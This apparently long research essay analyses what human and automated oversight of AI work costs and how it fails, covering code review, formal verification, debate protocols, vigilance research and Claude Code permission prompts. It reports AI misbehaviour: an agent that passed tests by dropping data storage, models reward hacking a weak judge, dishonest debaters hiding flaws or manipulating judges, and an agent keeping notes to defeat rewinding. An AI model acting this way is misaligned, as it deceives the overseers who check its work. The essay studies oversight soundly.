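The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, worked out a plan with it, and divided the work into small tasks that they could test separately. This preparation is part of the cost of oversight, but an operator who timed only the reading of finished code would miss it. Some of it, such as a file of instructions, can be used for many tasks.

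The developers rarely watched agents at work, and how closely they reviewed the results depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues would rely on the developer's exact knowledge of how it worked when making decisions. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

Reviews took longer partly because the developers had not written the code and so understood it less well. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how the code functioned in order to change something as small as a font size. The developers also had to review the whole change again whenever they asked for a correction, because the agent might have altered something else.

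Repeated correction seems to be common. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that AI completed 91.3% of Google DeepMind's internal code changes as of September 2026. But only 11.9% of requests to merge code needed fewer than three rounds of human instructions. For the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the work repeatedly or rewrite central parts. If a developer spends 20 minutes rereading a change after each of three rounds, the review takes an hour. The figures don't show how long each round took, though, and some rounds may need only a glance.

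The developers in the Microsoft study took shortcuts. Many checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, reviewed every line of a feature written in it, found that "they looked legit", and released it. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

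Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The shortcuts matter for the fifth premise because reviewers may be keeping review time stable by checking less, so a stable time is weak evidence that c has a ceiling. The researchers did not time any reviews or count the faults that developers missed. The tasks were relatively small, so the study can't show what happens when an agent works alone for a day.

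In security research, human checking has fallen behind AI output. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible flaws in open-source software as high or critical in severity. By the time Anthropic published its first update, specialists had carefully assessed 1,752 of them, or 28%. They found that 90.6% of those were real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical.

If the assessed flaws are typical, 1,752 reviews are more than enough to estimate how many of the reports are real. But software maintainers still have to check each of the other 4,450 to know which to fix. According to Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), people can now easily run many searches for flaws in parallel, and the bottleneck has moved to verifying, prioritising and repairing what they find.

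### Many cheap reviews or a few expensive ones

In 100 hours, an operator could do 3,000 two-minute reviews or 200 half-hour reviews. In the table, 5% of decisions are wrong. Quick reviewers catch 40% of the errors and thorough reviewers catch 95%, and neither group rejects any sound decisions.

| | 3,000 quick reviews | 200 thorough reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the sample, on average | 150 | 10 |
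| Errors found, on average | 60 | 9.5 |
| Estimated error rate | 2.0% | 4.75% |
| Margin of error | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |

The quick reviews find about six times as many errors, so they are better for correcting as many individual mistakes as possible. They are worse for measuring the error rate, because they give an estimate between 1.5% and 2.5% when the true rate is 5%. Reviewing some decisions both quickly and thoroughly would show how much the quick reviewers miss.

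Labels are the verdicts a system learns from in training, and the best mix of good and cheap ones depends on the budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to answer questions with two possible answers. It learned first from cheap labels, which came from a much smaller model and cost a notional ten cents each, and then from correct labels, which cost a notional $1 each.

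| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. When the budget was small, even unreliable labels improved the model. After enough of them, more cheap labels added little, and it became better to spend some of the budget on good ones. At $257, the best mix works out to about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones, with roughly half the money spent on each. Developers can also get more from the same labels by adding worked examples to the model's prompt. Two examples raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%.

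Larger models needed fewer good labels. In a test on exam-style questions, neither 256 nor 1,024 good labels reliably brought out the knowledge of an 8-billion-parameter model, but either number brought out most of the knowledge of a 70-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten good labels. Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's earlier training may have made the questions especially easy for it.

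These results give some support to the idea that developers may train powerful models on far fewer labels and spend much more on each, a possibility Shlegeris thinks people neglect. If c rises tenfold while the number of labels needed falls to a tenth, the cost of training feedback stays the same. Measuring an error rate does not bring this saving, because the sample size depends on the rate and the margin of error, however capable the system is.

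The experiment is a limited guide to human review. Its questions were short, and the models already had much of the knowledge they needed. The cheap labels came from a small model, whose mistakes may follow a different pattern from a hurried person's.

### Tests and summaries

Operators can also lower c by giving reviewers less to read. An agent can supply test results, a summary of its changes or a diagram of how data moves through a program. One developer in the Microsoft study thought people could stop reading agents' code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests covered everything the product's designers wanted.

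A review can take longer when the reviewer has to check more than the results. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The new version passed the tests, so a reviewer who looked only at the results would have approved it.

Summaries have a different weakness, which is that the agent under review often writes them. Another developer in the Microsoft study said the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time and sounded just as confident in those cases. A second AI system that argues against the first might expose such mistakes, but it adds steps to the review.

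### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof can replace much more of the reading. A person or an AI system first specifies, in a precise language, what the program must do. An AI system then writes a proof that the program meets this specification, and an ordinary program called a proof checker tests every step. People need to read the specification but not the proof, so c does not depend on the proof's length.

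Machine checking can greatly reduce how much of a proof a reviewer has to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Reading them at one line a second would take about 3,600 hours. The theorem itself is one sentence long, although a reader also has to check the definitions it uses. The original 1995 proof was only 129 pages long, but mathematicians needed months to verify it.

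In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied formal verification to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, which made them impractical for most software.

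The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these test programs would exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing alone could not establish this, because even an eight-byte input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and trying a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

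People still have to check that the proof is about the right property. A library that never crashes while opening photographs could still display the wrong picture. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. That property is essential, but a program that left every file at its full size would also have it.

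*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) divides the problem into three parts: whether the checker accepts the proof, whether the proved statement refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification expresses what people wanted. Software can test the second part automatically, but that test would not catch a requirement defined so that it is always true. AI systems also make mistakes when they write specifications. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a model required a number k to be smaller than the count of distinct items in a list, when it could also be equal. A proof based on that specification would not cover the case where the two are equal, and the program could fail there.

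A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside it. The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V chip, so a reviewer has to judge whether the real system matches the model. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime, supporting software that the program needed but the proof did not cover.

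Checking specifications can take a lot of work. The cryptography company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed carefully over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, reviewers might have to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, especially once Claude had put the formal statements beside their English versions.

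In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification services, also think that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. In one case they discuss, the head of Claude Code used a couple of short prompts to have a Claude model formalise some of Anthropic's software, and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They think such a run is very effective at finding bugs but does not yet establish that the code is correct.

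The cost per decision falls most when one specification covers many decisions. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* presents a system for translating material between two proof languages, from Rocq into Lean. People define once how to generate the specification for each task, so the human work stays constant however many translations the AI system completes. Theorem Labs reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. Translation suits this method because every item must meet the same requirement, which is to keep the meaning of the original.

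If a reviewer spends eight hours on a specification that governs 10,000 changes, each change takes about three seconds of the reviewer's time. If every change needs a new specification, each one takes eight hours. The number of specifications therefore has to grow more slowly than the number of decisions, which is easier for repetitive work than for software whose users keep asking for new features.

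Many low-stakes decisions also have requirements that nobody knows how to state formally. A proof could show that a customer-service system never refunds more than $20, but not that the system understood the complaint or replied tactfully. Someone still has to read the messages to judge that.

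## Shortening a review by having two AI systems argue

When nobody can state a requirement formally, a proof cannot replace the reviewer, but a debate between two AI systems might shorten the review. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018. The two systems take opposite sides of a question, and a human judge decides which is right. The safety case for a sealed datacentre relies on debate training. In theory, debate could keep the cost of one review, c, almost constant as AI work gets longer, because the judge settles only one disputed point.

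### Checking one disputed step

The simplest form of debate to follow by hand is cross-examination:

1. One AI system, the solver, gives an answer and writes out every step that led to it.
2. A second system, the critic, either accepts the answer or points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. The critic wins if the step is wrong, and the solver wins if it is right.

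Suppose an employee submits receipts for $14, $9, $23, $6, $31, $12, $8 and $17. The solver says they add up to $130 and shows its working:

| Step | Solver's working |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 + 9 = 23 |
| 2 | 23 + 23 = 46 |
| 3 | 46 + 6 = 52 |
| 4 | 52 + 31 = 83 |
| 5 | 83 + 12 = 105 |
| 6 | 105 + 8 = 113 |
| 7 | 113 + 17 = 130 |

The critic points to step 5. The judge looks up the total from step 4 ($83), the sixth receipt ($12) and the solver's result ($105). Since 83 + 12 is 95, the solver loses. The judge has checked one sum out of seven and still doesn't know the right total, which is $120.

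The judge doesn't need to know whether $83 is correct, because if it were wrong, the critic could have pointed to a mistake in an earlier step. Whenever the final total is wrong, the first incorrect running total must come from a faulty step, which an honest critic can point to. If every step is right, no critic can point to a real mistake. The judge would still check only one sum if there were a million receipts.

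### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's work in bits, or yes-or-no values. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of deciding the debate correctly.

They divide a calculation into s elementary steps, each of which combines two bits into one. The judge reads the number of the disputed step, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the step's two inputs and the solver's result. The total is:

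**bits inspected ≤ log₂(s) + 3**

That is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

No method can do much better. A judge who inspects 19 bits, choosing each one based on those already seen, can reach at most about 524,000 different places in the record. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge cannot reach some of those bits and would miss a change in one of them that changed the answer. The judge therefore needs to inspect at least 20 bits. Choosing places at random and accepting a one-in-three chance of error lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

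A million-bit input needs at least about 20 queries, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that this is enough however complex the problem. However, the number of queries their theorem guarantees will be enough depends on the length of the calculation. For a calculation of a trillion steps, it is 43.

They also prove that a class of problems called PSPACE/poly contains exactly the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory and a limited set of hints for each input length, though it may take an extremely long time. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in certain board games on very large boards.

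The full working for such a problem may be too long to write down, so the two systems begin with an ordinary debate of manageable length, which a computer could check. The solver then writes out every step of that check, the critic points to one step, and the judge inspects only that one.

This result assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. The assumption matters less when the solver has already done the work and recorded every step, because the critic can go through the record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic limit holds for systems with limited computing power or for debates between real language models.

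### Steps that need human judgement

A legal argument might include a step that only a person can judge, such as whether a clause is fair to both parties. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that two AI systems can settle a dispute about a long piece of work with a constant number of human judgements, even when it includes such steps. For a contract drafted by AI, people would judge a few sentences, and would not need to judge more if the contract were ten times as long.

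This count includes only the questions that people answer. The time to find the right place in the record still grows with the logarithm of the record's length, as in the later paper.

The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of the honest AI system as well as the judge's. The honest system needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. But the solver must write out its whole argument in a form that people could check completely given enough time.

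People also disagree with one another, so the 2023 paper includes a version for uncertain judgements. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The solver excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes the prediction, the operator asks many people and compares their answers with it.

The number of answers this takes doesn't depend on the length of the work, but it can be very large. It grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly the final result depends on small changes in people's answers. When K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to one question, because it takes that many to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point in the prediction. A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and nobody has tuned the protocol for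 practical use.

All these guarantees also depend on the judge being right, or at least right on average. In cross-examination, a single verdict decides the whole debate, and the AI systems choose which step the judge rules on. If a judge would misjudge one step in 10,000, a million-step record has about 100 such steps. A dishonest critic that could predict one of them could overturn a correct answer, and a dishonest solver could hide its mistake in a step that the judge would wrongly accept.

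A majority vote among several judges would reduce random errors, but not mistakes they all make. The 2023 paper leaves open whether its results hold when human judgement is wrong on some set of questions, so debate still relies on the argument's sixth premise, that reviewers share no blind spot.

### Flaws that neither system can find

Writing out every step may take too much work for large tasks. In a recursive debate, the solver instead splits its answer into a few broad claims, the critic disputes one, and the solver splits that claim further. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to judge. A solver can exploit this process with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither system can find.

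*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. In a small version of the example, the solver falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. A critic can refute this by finding that 89 × 97 is 8,633.

If the number has hundreds of digits, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Both systems can then determine that one of the solver's claims is false, but the critic would have to factor the number to identify which one, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the solver splits its claim into ten parts, then splits the disputed part into ten in each of two more rounds, a critic that guesses each time has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching the flaw. Similar arguments also appeared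 in earlier debate experiments, though nobody had designed them.

In prover-estimator debate, the critic only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The solver must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose an argument has ten claims, one of them false, and neither system knows which. The critic gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified version with one round, the solver picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. The solver gains 0.1 points if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 points if it is false. Its average gain is zero, so hiding a flaw from both systems doesn't benefit the solver.

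The method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest solver can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its claims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the conclusion that most do can still hold even if a few of the studies are bad. An argument that needs all 50 of its claims to be true is much less stable. In code review, the solver might have to supply many overlapping tests so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any single one.

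The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the critic may lose to a dishonest solver on a particular one. The amount of computing the critic may need rises steeply with the number of claims in each split. One factor in the bound is 128 for two claims and about ten billion for ten. Three of the present authors found and corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

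*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to every individual question. The critic can win by showing that an argument is too fragile. Otherwise, it picks a claim at random, with the odds set by how much each claim matters.

For example, the solver might say that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion when most do not. At least 17 of those 66 claims must then be false, so checking one at random will find a false claim about 26% of the time. If the solver says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and a random check might find it 2% of the time. The critic would object that the second argument is too fragile.

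When claims rest on further claims, the critic has to pick a false claim at every level. If there are d levels and ρ measures how fragile each split is, one debate is guaranteed only a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing a false answer, so the operator has to repeat the debate about ρᵈ times. In the example with 66 papers, ρ is 4.

| Levels | Claims at the lowest level, with 99 per split | Approximate number of debates, with ρ at 4 |
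|---|---|---|
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 1,024 |
| 10 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 1 million |

This takes far less human time than checking everything, but it sets no fixed limit on c. At two minutes a judgement, 64 debates take about two hours and 1,024 take 34 hours. Li and colleagues prove that no method that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do fundamentally better.

Their minimum is the total number of questions that the critic and the human judge need answered, so a critic that could reliably predict people's answers could take over most of the work. In the extreme case, the systems could write out and check every claim and leave one judgement to a person, but five levels would require 9.5 billion claims. An operator can save human time by spending more on computing if the critic predicts people's answers well.

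### Checking a single system

Debate also needs one of the two systems to argue honestly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that operators can count on this, or on the two systems being equally capable. They show how a person could check a single system instead, provided that a small share of wrong human judgements cannot change the result.

Suppose a result can be wrong only if more than 1% of the judgements behind it are wrong. If people check 300 of those judgements at random and find no errors, the rule for clean samples gives 95% confidence in the result, whether it rests on 10,000 judgements or ten million. The method must also ensure that the system combined the judgements correctly and cannot change its account once it knows what people will check.

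*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the operator saves a copy of the system's state and restores it before each question. The system therefore has no memory of the other questions and cannot adapt its answers to them. In a test where a classifier of handwritten digits replaced human judgement, a median of about 76 queries was enough to check calculations that used up to 67 million queries. The method's guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the operator doesn't restore, as an agent with access to files or the internet might.

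### Experiments with human judges

Experiments on debate have mostly tested short exchanges of arguments, which protect a judge much less than a complete record of every step. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgements on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

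With debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the judges who saw a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers made sure about half of them held a false belief about the topic. The debate percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

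In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study of claims about COVID-19, debate improved human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. The human judges were 70.1% accurate with debate.

Judges with that accuracy would raise too many false alarms to measure a low error rate. If they were right 70% of the time on both sound and unsound decisions, they would report a true error rate of 5% as 32%. The experiments used questions chosen to be hard for the participants, so trained reviewers might do much better on familiar work.

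Carro and colleagues improved accuracy by combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident judges. The weighted vote was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, but several people had to read each debate. Individual judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. An operator could accept the confident verdicts and review the rest more thoroughly, which would raise the average cost of a review.

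Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. These techniques moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

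The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so an average debate might mislead people less. But training could also select for persuasive techniques, since it rewards whatever convinces the judge.

### Experiments with weaker AI judges

Researchers also use weaker AI models as judges, partly to imitate people who oversee systems more capable than themselves. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models, with mixed results:

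| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, did about as well as guessing after it read the debates.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model as judge. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In those pairs, the judge approved bad answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge,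 and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

Debate can also help during training, when a system may learn to exploit its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether each answer was right. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers produced an accuracy of 77.3%.

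But in early runs the critic learned to exploit the judge too. It wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. The limit kept training stable, but it could prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

### What a debate costs

The bits in the theorems don't translate directly into minutes of review. Going from a million steps to a billion adds ten bits, which a person can read in a few seconds. But judging whether a single clause is fair might take a lawyer an hour, and it counts as one query in the theorems. The reviewer may also have to learn what the surrounding work is for before judging a disputed step.

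Liu and colleagues planned 15 minutes for each participant and paid $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. The session included instructions, a practice round and a questionnaire, so an experienced reviewer would probably need less time per debate. The longest possible debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment was 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. These studies used short debates of similar length, so they cannot show whether judging time stays constant as the underlying work gets longer.

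Cutting most of the debate could save more time. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds made no measurable difference. A reviewer could read a 150-word critique in well under a minute, although checking it might take much longer.

Even if every debate took exactly 15 minutes, total review time would still grow with the number of decisions people review.

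## How well people review when almost everything is fine

If a system gets 0.1% of its decisions wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time. The argument's sixth premise is that reviewers' verdicts are mostly right and that reviewers share no blind spot. It therefore needs a stricter test, based on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Missed errors don't cancel out over many reviews, because every miss makes the system look better than it is.

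People reviewing mostly good work tend to miss errors because their attention fades with time, they overlook rare things, and they defer to a system that is usually right.

### Attention fades

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. He found that people watching for brief, occasional signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

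Researchers still disagree about why people report fewer signals over time. People might become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, or they might demand stronger evidence before they report one. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one disc was slightly larger, which happened in 2% to 36% of rows. Over time, both correct reports and false alarms tended to fall, but participants' ability to tell the rows apart did not change. Other studies found a loss of ability, and some people may have stopped looking.

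Many of these experiments used signals that soon disappeared. Someone auditing a refund can look at it for as long as they like, so fading attention may matter less there, but people can still miss rare errors even with unlimited time.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

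Experts at work also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms that the 14 radiologists read showed cancer. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

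The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain the results, because the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real.

Reviewers may miss an even larger share of errors when errors are rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

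*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say they had found one, but their ability to recognise one did not clearly change. The effect was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

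Reviewers of AI decisions rarely get such feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate how much they miss. In some tasks without feedback, people start to count milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare, so a content moderator might begin to mark borderline posts as errors. Most of this research concerns images, and reviewing a contract or a program may be different.

Because of the prevalence effect, an operator who tests reviewers on a set in which half the decisions are wrong will overestimate the share of errors they catch at work. The effect can also make a system seem to improve more than it has. Suppose its error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 70%. If they raise no false alarms, the error rate they report will fall from 9% to 0.7%, which is an almost thirteenfold drop when the real one is tenfold.

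### Deference to the system

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
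|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment simulated the AI product, so it measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI. It does not show how often they respond that way in hospitals.

Deference especially undermines the sixth premise because it pushes every reviewer towards the same mistake. Even if three of the least experienced radiologists had voted independently on a mammogram with a wrong suggestion, the majority would have been right only about 10% of the time, less often than one of them alone.

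*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave too little weight to AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. But they also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

Following a reliable system can be sensible for someone who wants the right answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice led to worse decisions than no advice. But an auditor has to find the cases where the system is wrong, which are the cases where deferring to it does harm.

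*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients in a 2025 study caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as incorrect statements.

### A test with planted commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between human approval and an automated check of its programming agent's commands. The company was about to make the automated check the default and published the comparison to justify that change.

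Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people click through by reflex, but a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, because most commands are harmless.

The experiment is better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

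| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. The testers added very little to the check because they stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

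Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Research on vigilance would predict this difference, although each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were obviously dangerous, both of which should have made the task easier. Anthropic's article doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

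Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Many users had already stopped reviewing some commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, and by June about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, but this helps only if they read those changes much more carefully than the testers read their prompts.

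### What it costs to find one error

When errors are rare, even a perfect reviewer spends a long time finding each one. The average time per error found is:

**time per error found = time per review / (error rate × share of errors caught)**

The table assumes five minutes per review.

| Error rate | Hours per error found if reviewers catch every error | Hours if they catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 5.6 |
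| 1% | 8.3 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 83 | 278 |
| 0.01% | 833 | 2,778 |

When review costs $60 an hour, finding one error costs about $500 at an error rate of 1% and about $50,000 at 0.01%. Few operators would pay $50,000 to correct a mistaken $50 refund.

When an operator samples decisions to measure an error rate rather than to catch individual errors, a sample with no errors is still informative. But the operator can't easily distinguish such a sample from one that nobody read properly.

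Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, based on research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, explains why the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises sharply as the AI improves. Reviewing takes effort, and if the AI is almost always right, that effort almost never changes the result. A company might respond by delaying a better system, accepting occasional failures without review, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

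Yin, Su and Li prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If reviewers receive a fixed bonus for each correct answer, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated payment rules that depend only on accuracy might slow this growth, but the pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

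In a simple version of the model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, catches a share e of the AI's errors, and bears a cost of e²/2 dollars per decision. The reviewer earns a bonus of R dollars for each correct answer. Extra effort helps earn the bonus only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p, so the reviewer's best choice is e = R × p. To get reviewers to catch half the errors, the operator must offer $50 per correct answer if p is 1%, and $5,000 if p is 0.01%.

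These absurd sums arise partly because pay in the model can't fall below zero. If the operator could fine reviewers $5,000 for each missed error, they would make the same effort at p = 0.01%, and the average fine would be only 25 cents per decision. But few employers could impose such a fine, and they would first need another way to find the missed errors.

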